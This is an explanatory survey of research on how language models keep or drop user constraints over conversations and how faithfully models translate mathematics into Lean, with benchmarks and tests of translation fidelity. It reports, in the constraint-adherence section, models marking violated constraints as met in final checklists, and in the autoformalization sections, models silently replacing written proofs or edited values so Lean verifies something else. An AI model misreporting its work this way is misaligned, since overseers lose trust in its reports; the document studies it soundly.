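Most of the improvement comes from detecting a conflict and dropping the answer that caused it. Locating the conflict adds 3 points. The full method took about 1.5 times as long as direct answering. A majority vote over 20 attempts took more than 2.5 times as long and improved consistency much less.

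A system that answered "unknown" to everything would be perfectly consistent, so the share of such answers matters. Salla and colleagues report that it changed by less than 1 percentage point, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The solver check made another 32% of groups consistent, and changing even one in five answers in those groups to "unknown" would raise the share by about 6 points, unless other answers changed from "unknown" to something else. They also report two baseline accuracies for DeepSeek-R1, 80% and 68%, without explaining the difference. The improvement in consistency is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures need confirmation.

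### Commitments that users withdraw

The ledger in DRIFT-BENCH only grows, but users also drop requirements. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) studies relapse, in which a model keeps following a requirement after the user has withdrawn it. For example, a user asks a coding assistant to define a function called `audit_log` in every solution and later cancels the request. The assistant keeps defining the function, sometimes next to a comment saying that it was removed.

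Zhu's system, ReBIND, stores each requirement with a small program that checks it. When the user withdraws a requirement, the system keeps a record of it, called a tombstone, but no longer enforces it. Before the model answers, the system compiles the requirements still in force into a fresh specification, which replaces the conversation in the prompt.

Unlike Kawada, Zhu gave the versions with and without a ledger the same token budget and number of attempts. With Qwen3 8B, the relapse rate was 25.0% when the retry system had no information about withdrawals and 2.5% when it received reports from the ledger. The rate was zero in 402 runs when the system compiled the specification in advance. The retries therefore helped mainly because the ledger identified what to correct.

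The requirements in these tests were very simple, mostly to add an empty function to a short Python program. In a related test, compiling the specification raised the share of outputs with formatting that the checker could not read from 0.2% to 6.0%, and lowered scores by 3.4 points.

A model might keep the record itself, but *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) found that this can make it follow the rules less often. Llama 3.1 8B was told to list the current constraints before each answer, in conversations where users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. The share of active constraints it obeyed fell from 79% to 59%, and its list was exactly right only 0.3% of the time. After training, it wrote the correct list on 92% of turns in conversations like those it was trained on, but it had not learned to obey the rules it listed, and relapse in those conversations rose from 11.0% to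 25.8%.

Further training on pairs of the model's own answers, in which the worse answer usually followed a withdrawn rule, cut relapse to 4.2%. But the training as a whole lowered accuracy on IFEval, a general test of instruction following, from 72.5% in the original model to 66.0%.

Even a perfect record of the rules helped only partly. Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained model a program-written list of the rules in force, and the share of conversations without any error rose from 29% to 39%. Relapse stayed about the same, at 14.8% compared with 13.0%. When the list also included the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, relapse rose to 38.0%.

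In Zhu's study, a one-sentence note about a withdrawal had the opposite effect, reducing relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%. The two studies used different models, wording and kinds of rule, so the effect of mentioning withdrawn rules remains unsettled. In both, relapse was lower when the prompt listed only the requirements in force than when it mentioned withdrawn ones.

### Tests on stronger models

Kawada tested no closed-weight models, and nobody appears to have published a replication with stronger models. Relapse may be mainly a problem of small models. In Zhu's tests, Qwen3 8B's relapse rate rose from 1.1% with two added functions to 40.3% with eight, but two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, showed no relapse in about 600 runs each.

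Stronger models can still break constraints that remain in force. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models with a separate benchmark also called DriftBench. Each model wrote a research proposal from a brief with five to eight hard constraints, then revised it over six turns in response to requests such as "Make it more novel". In separate calls that did not affect the conversation, the models restated the constraints almost perfectly.

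The table gives the percentage of these conversations in which the final proposal departed from a constraint that the model had restated correctly.

| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 98.7 |

The rates depend heavily on the judge, and Opus rated about 91% of the departures it found as stretching a constraint rather than clearly violating it. But both judges and the human raters found that adherence fell under pressure. The human raters found a violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6% of those revised under pressure.

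The brief stayed in the prompt throughout, so the restatements don't test memory over long conversations. They do show that the models could still read the constraints when their proposals departed from them, which is evidence against forgetting as the explanation here. In their final checklists, five commercial models included 229 of the constraints they had departed from. They marked 223 of these as met and none as broken.

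## Proof assistants and theorems that differ from the text

A Lean file contains definitions, a theorem statement and a proof, and every defined term keeps one meaning throughout. If Lean accepts the file, the statement follows from those definitions and Lean's axioms, the basic assumptions it uses without proof.

Lean can accept a theorem that hasn't been fully proved. The keyword `sorry` makes Lean treat an unproved step as proved, and an author can add an axiom that assumes the hard part of the proof. Lean can list both, so a serious check requires a proof with neither.

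Even then, the file may prove a different theorem from the one in the text. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of the sentence "There are infinitely many odd numbers among the natural numbers". If a translator writes "prime" for "odd" and proves that there are infinitely many primes, Lean accepts the file, because that theorem is also true. Someone still has to compare the definitions and the statement with the text to know that Lean has verified the right theorem. To trust the written proof, they also have to compare the arguments.

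These comparisons matter more as models prove harder theorems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reported that the full argument exists as computer code that Alpöge admits he does not yet fully understand. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. But the first article reported that nobody outside the team had yet said they had confirmed that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis. Both reports can be true if the specialists checked only that Lean accepts the code.

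### A correct proof from a false one

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks, both called autoformalization. In the first, someone has already translated the theorem correctly, and a model has to turn a written proof of it into a Lean proof. In the second, the model has to translate a whole text, including its definitions and arguments, without changing the meaning. The usual test for the first task is only that Lean accepts some proof of the theorem.

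They gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof claims that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, which gives:

- p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

It then claims that both factors are nonnegative. Trying x = 0 refutes both claims, since p(0) is 1 but the product is −1, and x − 1 is negative there. The correct factorization has the double root at 1:

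- p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

The square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem follows. When the model was asked to write the false argument in Lean, it instead returned a proof with the correct roots, and Lean accepted it. A user who took this to confirm the written proof would have been wrong.

The same can happen with a correct proof. Another example is the theorem that if a matrix A is symmetric (aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ), the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. The written proof first changes to coordinates in which A is diagonal. The model's Lean proof skips this step and uses the symmetry to rewrite the sum of aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ as a sum of squares. Both proofs are valid, but Lean checked only the second.

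These substitutions arise because the systems don't compare the Lean proof with the written one. The model drafts a Lean proof, Lean reports errors, and the model revises until Lean accepts the proof. If the written proof contains a false step, Lean will reject any faithful translation, so the model can succeed only by departing from the text.

### Four derivatives in the paper and five in Lean

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, asks whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can, based on an unreleased model's construction of a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth external force, speeds up without bound in a finite time. The model's agents found the proof in about 88 hours,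 and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

OpenAI released a 166-page paper along with Lean code. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes the code as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and found that some intermediate steps differ.

Their first example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns undoing a derivative. Let F be a smooth function of two periodic variables with an average of zero, and let N be the derivative in a certain fixed direction. N⁻¹F is then the function with an average of zero whose derivative in that direction is F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order r. For every whole number m from 0 up, the two versions are:

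- paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants Cₘ and Kₘ do not depend on F. Lean's bound is weaker because its right side includes one more order of derivatives, which can be much larger. For example, if F is a wave that repeats 100 times across the unit interval, each derivative multiplies its size by 2π × 100, or about 628. Ignoring the constants, Lean's bound then allows N⁻¹F to be about 628 times as large as the paper's bound does.

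The difference comes from how fast each proof requires the terms of a sum to shrink. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole-number frequencies. Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of up to about 1 + |k|, where |k| is the size of the frequency. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of F makes the terms shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)³. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink with the fourth power, which requires one more derivative. With two frequencies, any power above 2 gives a finite sum, so the paper's third power is enough. The paper's bound therefore looks correct, but Lean did not verify it.

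In the second example, both the bound and the argument differ. The paper proves that two solutions of the constructed problem must be equal, and part of the proof bounds a quantity that involves the difference in their pressures. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference in velocity within a region. Lean's bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place. The paper has an estimate that bounds the size of the difference by how quickly it varies, but not the reverse, so the estimate cannot turn Lean's bound into the paper's. The paper cites a published theorem for a key step, while the Lean proof takes another route that needs only a simpler case of that theorem. Lean's version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time rather than almost every time.

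### What stands and who has checked it

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They object only to treating the code as a check on the written proof. They used GPT-6 Astra to help find the discrepancies and then compared the paper and code by hand. This was slow, so they present only two examples. OpenAI could reply that "results" in the description of the code means the main theorems, not every lemma used to prove them.

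OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. That would explain the discrepancies, but it would also mean that Lean has checked only one of the proofs. Anders Hansen, one of the critics, told the newspaper that he thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem.

Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Until someone rewrites or carefully reads the paper, confidence in the theorem depends mainly on the Lean proof and on how well its statement matches the official problem.

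That problem has several versions, and the Lean code addresses two that allow an external force. On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have proved a breakdown without any force. According to the first Hindustan Times report, their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they have not yet released.

People can check a formal statement without understanding the proof. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations used in particle physics, is mathematically consistent. This is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists confirmed that the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof. Their check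 supports the theorem, but OpenAI had not published the prose proof, so outside readers cannot yet compare it with the code.

### A least number that does not exist

In the Navier–Stokes examples, the translator changed a bound and the argument for it. A definition can also change its meaning even though the translation appears to follow the text closely. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that makes two definitions and a claim:

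1. Let n be the least natural number for which a given equation in n and some other variables has no solution in natural numbers.
2. Let r = 1/(n + 1).
3. Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The claim is ordinary algebra if r is a number. But if the equation is x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, it has a solution for every natural number n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no n meets the condition. The text has not defined n or r, and its last line does not refer to anything.

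A Lean translation can define n with `sInf`, a function that returns the least element of a set of natural numbers. Lean functions must return a value for every input, and `sInf` returns 0 for the empty set. The code therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean verifies that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. Lean reports no error because the code contains none, but the translation has changed "the least number with this property" to "the least number with this property, or 0 if there isn't one".

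The textbook's definition, like the definition of "Vulcan", assumes that something exists. The `sInf` version avoids this assumption only because it has a different meaning.

A default value does no harm if the file also proves that the set is not empty. A translator can make this proof compulsory by using `Nat.find`, which returns the least number with a given property but requires a proof that such a number exists. Nobody could supply that proof for x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, so Lean would reject the definition. The list function that requires a proof that the position it deletes is in the list works the same way.

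### How far the undecidability argument reaches

From this example, Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem". They have in mind a translator that must always produce an answer, which is either a faithful translation or the verdict that the text cannot be translated. For the textbook example, the translator would have to determine whether the least number exists. The argument that no program can always do this runs as follows:

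1. The halting problem asks whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question for all programs.
2. For any program, one can construct an equation in n and nine other variables that has a solution exactly when the program stops on the input n.
3. With that equation in the definition, the least number exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
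4. Even a machine that could answer every halting question could not always decide this. It could test one input after another, but if the program stopped on all of them, the search would never end. Known theorems rule out every other method too.

Replacing the condition on n with longer alternations of "for every" and "there is" gives still harder versions. Here, "harder than any computational problem" means that for each level in the standard ranking of undecidable problems, some possible text leads to a question at that level or above. The phrase has this meaning because the ranking covers only problems at a finite level.

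The theorem concerns a translator that is right about every possible text. It doesn't measure how hard ordinary texts are to translate, and most mathematical texts define numbers that obviously exist or that the author has shown to exist. A similar theorem rules out a program that decides every statement of arithmetic, yet language models prove difficult theorems in Lean.

A translator could also avoid the problem by answering "I can't tell". Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator will have to do this in many cases, so the result doesn't rule out a system that sometimes declines to answer but is always right when it answers.

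Their argument also depends on a strict idea of faithfulness. If the number does not exist, they count every translation that Lean accepts as a mistranslation. But a translator could write "if there is such a number, then the identity holds". Lean could verify this without anyone knowing whether the number exists, and readers would see the premise the text left unstated. Someone who considers this version faithful has no reason to think that translating the sentence requires solving the undecidable problem.

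The errors in the Navier–Stokes code came from a process that rewards acceptance by Lean and includes no comparison of the proofs. Undecidability doesn't explain these errors either, since anyone who finds the two lines can see that m + 4 and m + 5 are different.

### Textbooks and physics problems

Bastounis and colleagues report that Meta claimed in spring 2026 to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted. On the Lean community's forum, Jack McCarthy wrote that he couldn't find an accurate translation of any target statement in one book, although Meta reported translating 56% of them. Brian Nugent wrote that the results proved in an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Meta's project had checked whether translations were faithful, but mostly by using other models. Bastounis and colleagues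 quote only critics, whose comments do not give an error rate for the whole collection.

*FormalScience* reports how often Lean translations of university physics problems differ from the original text. A physicist worked with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for up to a month, at a cost of about $50, to translate 200 problems and their solutions. Lean accepted all 200, but many of the proofs verified something other than the physics. The paper sorts the differences into four categories, and one problem can belong to several.

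| Category | What changes | Example | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notational collapse | A physical object becomes a simpler mathematical one | A quantum state, which is a vector, becomes a single complex number | Over 75% in quantum mechanics |
| Abstraction elevation | A general algebraic fact replaces a calculation | x − 0 = x replaces an integral for electric potential energy | About 25% |
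| Proof strategy substitution | A different argument proves the same statement | "Equal functions have equal derivatives" replaces direct differentiation | About 33% |
| Implicit premise selection | An unstated assumption becomes an explicit premise | A derivative formula gets the premise that it never divides by zero | About 25% |

Notational collapse is a change of type, and it can alter the result. One problem multiplies out ½(q − ip)(q + ip), where q is position, p is momentum and i is the square root of −1. In quantum mechanics, q and p are operators, so the order of multiplication matters, and in suitable units qp − pq = i. The expansion is then:

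- ½(q² + p² + i(qp − pq)) = ½(q² + p² − 1)

The Lean version declares q and p as complex numbers, for which qp = pq, so the middle term disappears and the result is ½(q² + p²). Lean accepted a theorem that is true of complex numbers but lacks the −1 that comes from quantum mechanics.

*FormalScience* calls implicit premise selection the only unambiguously beneficial kind of drift. Physicists often leave out conditions such as "this quantity is not zero", and Lean won't accept the proof until someone supplies them, which lets readers see what the argument depends on. Only 2% of the examples showed this kind of drift and no other.

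An explicit premise can also replace the argument. One problem asks for a derivation of Gauss's law for gravity, which relates the flow of a field through a surface to the mass inside. The main step is the divergence theorem, which turns an integral over a volume into one over its surface. The Lean version has two premises and a conclusion:

- V₁ = 4πG × V₂
- S = V₁
- therefore S = 4πG × V₂

V₁, V₂ and S are supposed to be integrals, but the code declares them only as real numbers. It states the divergence theorem as the premise S = V₁, and the proof just substitutes one symbol for another. This premise assumes most of what the problem asked for, unlike a premise about division by zero, which limits where an argument applies. A reader can tell the two kinds of premise apart because both appear at the top of the theorem, but Lean treats them the same way.

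The paper also tested models on translating only the problem statements. Lean accepted 51.5% of the translations by Kimina 7B, a small model trained for autoformalization, but a judging model found that only 10.5% preserved the logic of the original. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 14.5% and 76.5%. Across all the methods, the correlation between acceptance and preservation of meaning was close to zero. This suggests that a method's acceptance rate is of little use in predicting how well it preserves meaning, and it doesn't support the trade-off between the two that *FormalScience* describes.

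The absolute rates are uncertain, because GPT-5.1's rate fell from 76.5% to 28% under a second, stricter judge. The rates also may not apply to other subjects. Lean does not directly support vector calculus or the standard notation of quantum mechanics, so the translators often had no faithful version that Lean would accept. They would not have faced that obstacle in areas of mathematics that Mathlib covers well.

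## Tests of whether a translation keeps the meaning

Lean cannot compare a formal statement with its source. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) calls review by people who know the proof assistant and its library the most reliable way to do this. But people also mistranslate. An expert review of the human-written Lean statements in two standard collections, reported in *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found errors of meaning in 16.4% of those in miniF2F, which consists mostly of competition and school problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which covers undergraduate textbooks.

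Reviewers also can't keep up with models that translate whole textbooks, so researchers use automatic tests:

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checking | Formal statement | Accepted or rejected | Well-typed statements with another meaning |
| Attempted proof | Formal statement | Proof, refutation or no result | True statements that differ from the source |
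| Translation back into prose | Source and formal statement | Similarity of two texts | Errors that disappear in the second translation |
| Model as judge | Source and formal statement | Verdict, sometimes with reasons | Differences the model overlooks |
| Comparison with a reference | Formal statement and a trusted formal version | Proofs in both directions, or none | Mistakes in the reference |
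| Probing by consequences | Source and formal statement | Score for agreement on the probes | Differences that no probe exposes |

### The extreme value theorem in Lean

Mohammad and Sheikh use the extreme value theorem as an example: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. With the names changed for readability, their faithful Lean version is:

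```
theorem extreme_value {S : Set ℝ}
    (compact : IsCompact S) (nonempty : S.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (continuous : ContinuousOn f S) :
    ∃ x ∈ S, ∀ y ∈ S, f y ≤ f x
```

The three premises in round brackets are that S is compact, that S contains at least one number, and that f is continuous on S. The last line means that, for some x in S, f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y in S.

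If we delete the premise `nonempty`, the statement still type-checks, because every remaining expression has the type it needs. But the theorem now has to hold for the empty set too. The empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, but it contains no x, so the conclusion is false and any attempt to prove this version will fail. A failed attempt is only weak evidence of an error, since provers also fail on true theorems that are too hard for them. In this case, Lean can show that the statement is false by proving its negation, with the empty set as the counterexample.

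An attempted proof does not expose a version that keeps all three premises but swaps the quantifiers in the last line:

- ∀ y ∈ S, ∃ x ∈ S, f y ≤ f x

This requires only that for every y there is some x with f(x) ≥ f(y). Taking x = y proves it for any f, so it doesn't imply that f has a maximum.

Translating the formal statement back into prose could expose the swapped quantifiers, unless the model corrects them to match the familiar theorem. It would probably miss the deleted premise, because the version without `nonempty` translates literally as "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", which is the original sentence word for word. Mathematicians leave "nonempty" out of the English because they take it for granted. A faithful formal version has to add it, since the literal one is false for the empty set.

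### Probing by consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh's own test, Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting, needs no reference translation. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the source and writes probes, which are short statements with a known relation to the theorem. For the extreme value theorem, "x² has a maximum on the numbers from 0 to 1" should follow. "The function f(x) = x has a maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1" should not.
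2. A model translates the probes into Lean, and the system drops any that do not type-check.
3. Lean tries, for up to 30 seconds per query, to prove that the candidate statement implies a probe or that a probe implies the candidate.
4. The system compares the results with the expected ones and computes a score between 0 and 1. It accepts the candidate at 0.93 or above, rejects it below 0.78 and sends anything in between to a person.

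The test needs to check implication in both directions. A translation stronger than the source would pass if the test checked only that the translation implies the source, and a weaker one would pass if it checked only that the source implies the translation.

The probes target four classes of drift, in quantifiers, hypotheses, conclusions and types. For each class, software makes a mechanical change to the source, such as dropping a hypothesis, and the model writes probes that distinguish the original from the changed version. In a pilot study of 400 machine translations, these four classes covered 94% of the drift that people found.

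The benchmark is called DriftBench, a name it shares with two unrelated benchmarks for conversations. It has 2,183 pairs of statements by the paper's count, although the breakdown by class adds up to 2,132. The table gives the percentage of drifted statements that each test detected while raising false alarms on about 3% of faithful statements (2% for type checking).

| Test | All drift | Quantifiers | Hypotheses | Conclusions | Types |
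|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type checking | 11.4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 31 |
| Attempted proof | 41.2 | 46 | 62 | 33 | 18 |
| Translation back into prose | 58.9 | 66 | 61 | 59 | 40 |
| Model as judge | 63.3 | 74 | 67 | 64 | 42 |
| Fingerprinting | 89.6 | 94 | 93 | 91 | 66 |

The paper's abstract attributes the 41.2% to type checking, but the results table attributes it to attempted proof. The abstract's label is probably wrong, because the paper defines its classes of drift as errors in well-typed statements, and type checking should catch none of those. Yet it caught 11.4% of the drifted statements. Software made these statements by editing correct ones, and some edits must have produced statements that Lean rejects, most often when the edit changed a type. Such pairs don't belong in the benchmark under its own definition.

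Mohammad and Sheikh also tested 384 model-produced translations with no planted errors. They measured agreement with experts by κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. Fingerprinting reached 0.77 and model judges 0.58, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.81.

Their mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. If each probe has a chance α of exposing an error, k independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − α)ᵏ. They estimate α at 0.31 for type errors, so eight probes should catch about 95% of them. The measured rate was 66%, which suggests that no available probe can expose some of these errors. Lean also fails to find about 7% of the proofs it needs within the time limit. The guarantee subtracts that 7% once for each probe, so it gives no assurance for the 32 probes in the main experiment, where the subtractions total more than 100%.

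One of their case studies is a false theorem that passed the fingerprint test. The original theorem is that a homomorphism between groups is injective if its kernel is trivial. This means that if a map respects the group operation and sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. Mohammad and Sheikh classify this as convention drift, a change of notational convention that no probe can detect, and warn that such drift could contaminate formal libraries. Their separate test, which compares the translation's types with those expected from the source, does flag the switch. But the switch changes more than convention, because the theorem is false for monoids. For example, addition maps pairs of natural numbers to natural numbers and sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends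 both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A direct attempt to refute the translated theorem could have shown that it was false.

### When all provable statements are equivalent

Mohammad and Sheikh count a formal statement F as faithful if F ↔ N can be proved from Lean's library for nearly every formal version N that competent mathematicians would accept. This definition fails for theorems, because if F and N can both be proved from the library, so can F ↔ N. A proof of F → N can ignore F and use the proof of N, and the same works in reverse. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" is therefore equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes". The extreme value theorem with swapped quantifiers is also equivalent to the correct version, although Mohammad and Sheikh call it unfaithful.

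Probes have the same problem. Any probe P that follows from a theorem is itself a theorem, so F → P is provable for every statement F. With unlimited time, any two provable statements would have the same fingerprint. The method has a sound basis for detecting drift that makes a statement false, as deleting `nonempty` does, but detecting drift into another true statement depends on Lean running out of time before it finds a proof. Thirty seconds may be enough to derive a special case from the right theorem but not to prove it without that theorem, in which case a better prover would make the test worse.

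The BEq metric compares a candidate translation with a trusted reference by assuming one and trying to prove the other, then repeating this in the opposite direction. It deliberately limits how the proof can be found, allowing only `exact?`, a command that searches for a single fact that completes the proof, or a language model restricted to 11 of Lean's proof commands. These methods are meant to be enough to convert one wording into another but not to prove a theorem from scratch. BEq also requires the proof to mention the assumed statement by name, because `exact?` might otherwise look up a theorem that is already in Lean's library, such as the theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

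The restrictions make BEq miss many legitimate rewordings. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that nearly all the translations BEq accepted were correct, but BEq recognized only 46.7% of the correct translations on miniF2F and 16.3% on ProofNet. A later version, BEq+, replaces the language model with fixed proof strategies, so it gives the same result every time.

The restrictions also let some wrong statements through. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 pairs of non-equivalent statements, and BEq+ accepted 54 of them as equivalent. In some proofs the final command used only the library, while other proofs named the assumed statement without needing it.

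Their alternative specifies which steps may lead from one statement to the other:

- rearranging the logic without adding or removing content
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library
- adding a variable or filling one in
- weakening the statement in a fixed way, for example by dropping one half of an "and"

The method requires a chain of such steps in each direction. A program checks for these chains in the proof object that Lean verifies, because the commands that produced the proof may not show what it used. The method accepted none of the 100 pairs. On 1,303 pairs from a standard test set, it recognized 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted none, while BEq+ recognized 61.8% and wrongly accepted 10.

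This makes a stronger prover safe to use. Li and colleagues first asked a language model only for proofs that compile. Under two of their four prompts, it proved both directions for about two in five non-equivalent pairs. None of the 104 non-equivalent pairs still passed after an audit based on the permitted steps. The best prompt raised the share of equivalent pairs recognized from 65.4% to 81.1%.

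A candidate translation that copies a mistake from the reference still passes, which matters if more than a third of ProofNet's statements contain mistakes. The labels in such tests are also uncertain. When Li and colleagues rechecked the 1,303 pairs, the number counted as equivalent fell from 471 to 369.

### Readings from a grammar

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, compare a model's formula with formulas that a program derives from the sentence itself. The program uses the English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand, and proceeds as follows:

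1. A parser lists the structures that the grammar allows for the sentence.
2. Fixed rules turn each structure they cover into one or more first-order formulas, with several formulas if the sentence is ambiguous.
3. The program matches predicate names by spelling or base form, so that "saw" and "see" count as the same.
4. Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of the derived ones.

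The system certifies the formula if it finds a match. It rejects the formula only if a complete search finds no match, and abstains if the search is incomplete. It gives malformed formulas a separate verdict. Z3 has no library of facts about the predicates, so two statements aren't equivalent just because both are true. Two formulas must have the same truth value in every possible situation, whatever "late" or "refund" means.

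Clark and Katz paired 2,000 long sentences with formulas and planted one error in half of the formulas. *FOL-Proof* judged every one correctly. The best model judge, Qwen2.5 7B, was right 74.4% of the time. It accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. A test that translated from logic to English and back accepted only 0.9% of the correct formulas. All the model judges were small models from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how far *FOL-Proof* would beat a leading model of 2026.

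*FOL-Proof* agreed with the benchmarks on at least 99.7% of model-written formulas. The few false acceptances came from readings that the grammar permits but the benchmark does not. In five cases it certified "some A is not P" as "no A is P", a reading few speakers would intend.

The system achieves high accuracy by leaving many questions unanswered. In one test, Clark and Katz sent a problem to a reasoning program only if the system had certified every sentence in it. All the resulting answers were right, but only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 56.7% in ProntoQA and 70.2% in RuleTaker, another set of simple rules, received an answer. Without certification, using the first translation that ran gave the right answer to 76.5% of the ProofWriter questions, and 85.2% of the answers it gave were correct. The system's rules also cover only a limited part of English, and Clark and Katz prepared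 a separate set of conventions for each kind of benchmark with a language model's help.

*FOL-Proof* can detect a wrong quantifier or a missing "not", but it isn't designed to detect equivocation. It checks one sentence at a time and matches names by spelling, so it could certify both premises of the "man" syllogism even though they use the same symbol for two meanings of the word.

### Model judges as a gate for Lean

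A language model can judge the translation of any sentence, but its verdict comes with no proof. Chen and colleagues found that leading models correctly judged up to 85.8% of 859 human-written translations. About a quarter of the 859 contain an error, so a judge that approved all of them would be right about 74% of the time.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to decide when a Lean result should count as evidence. To find the first error in a written proof, the system splits the proof into small inferences, turns the suspicious ones into explicit claims and translates these into Lean. Without the splitting, a prover might skip the faulty step. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a direct proof that a implies c confirms neither step.

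Before Lean tries to prove a claim, a model scores its translation:

score = √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score

Each part of the score lies between 0 and 1. The premise and conclusion scores are averages over the assumptions and claims that the model lists from the source. The overall score covers properties such as the direction of an implication. If the score is too low, the system revises the translation or treats the result as inconclusive. For the extreme value theorem, a missing `nonempty` would lower the premise score only if the model listed nonemptiness as an assumption even though the English sentence doesn't state it.

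Wang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 350 olympiad problems with proofs written by an older model. The system correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 81.43% of cases, compared with 72.29% when GPT-5.4 read the proofs directly. When they relaxed the thresholds for accepting translations, the system's accuracy fell to 70.86%, so the formal evidence no longer helped.

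The gate itself is less reliable than this improvement suggests. Two experts reviewed 135 of the Lean statements without seeing the gate's verdicts:

| Experts' judgment | Gate accepted | Gate rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 105 | 10 |
| Unfaithful | 13 | 7 |

The gate accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful statements, and six of those 13 were empty or trivial propositions. Filtering raised the share of faithful statements from 85% to 89%. Twenty unfaithful statements are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but they show that a Lean proof can pass this gate and still prove a different claim.

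### Changing the source to see whether the translation follows

Another test is to change a number in the source and check whether the translation changes with it, as a faithful one should. This requires no judgment about the whole translation. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made 2,637 such changes to theorems and written proofs and gave the edited texts to seven models. In one example, a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and the edit changes the 14 to 16. A faithful translation would contain the false step 2x = 16, and Lean could then report the error.

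When numbers and symbols in a proof were changed, most models restored the originals in their translations. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept the changes only 6.3% of the time on average. Two systems built for translating proofs kept them more often, ProofBridge 41.8% of the time and ProofFlow 26.1%. These percentages exclude translations that contained neither the old version nor the new one. In one case, the edited proof rewrote 4 as 5², but ProofBridge still wrote 4 = 2².

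Gui and colleagues also deleted the justification for a step but kept its result. On miniF2F, the models supplied their own argument in 57% to 86% of the cases with a clear outcome. A proof that Lean accepts may therefore differ from the written one, as with the Navier–Stokes code.

The models followed changes to the theorem more often than changes to the proof. On miniF2F, ProofBridge followed about 80% of theorem changes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro followed only about 23%. The failures may be partly due to prompting the models for Lean code that compiles.

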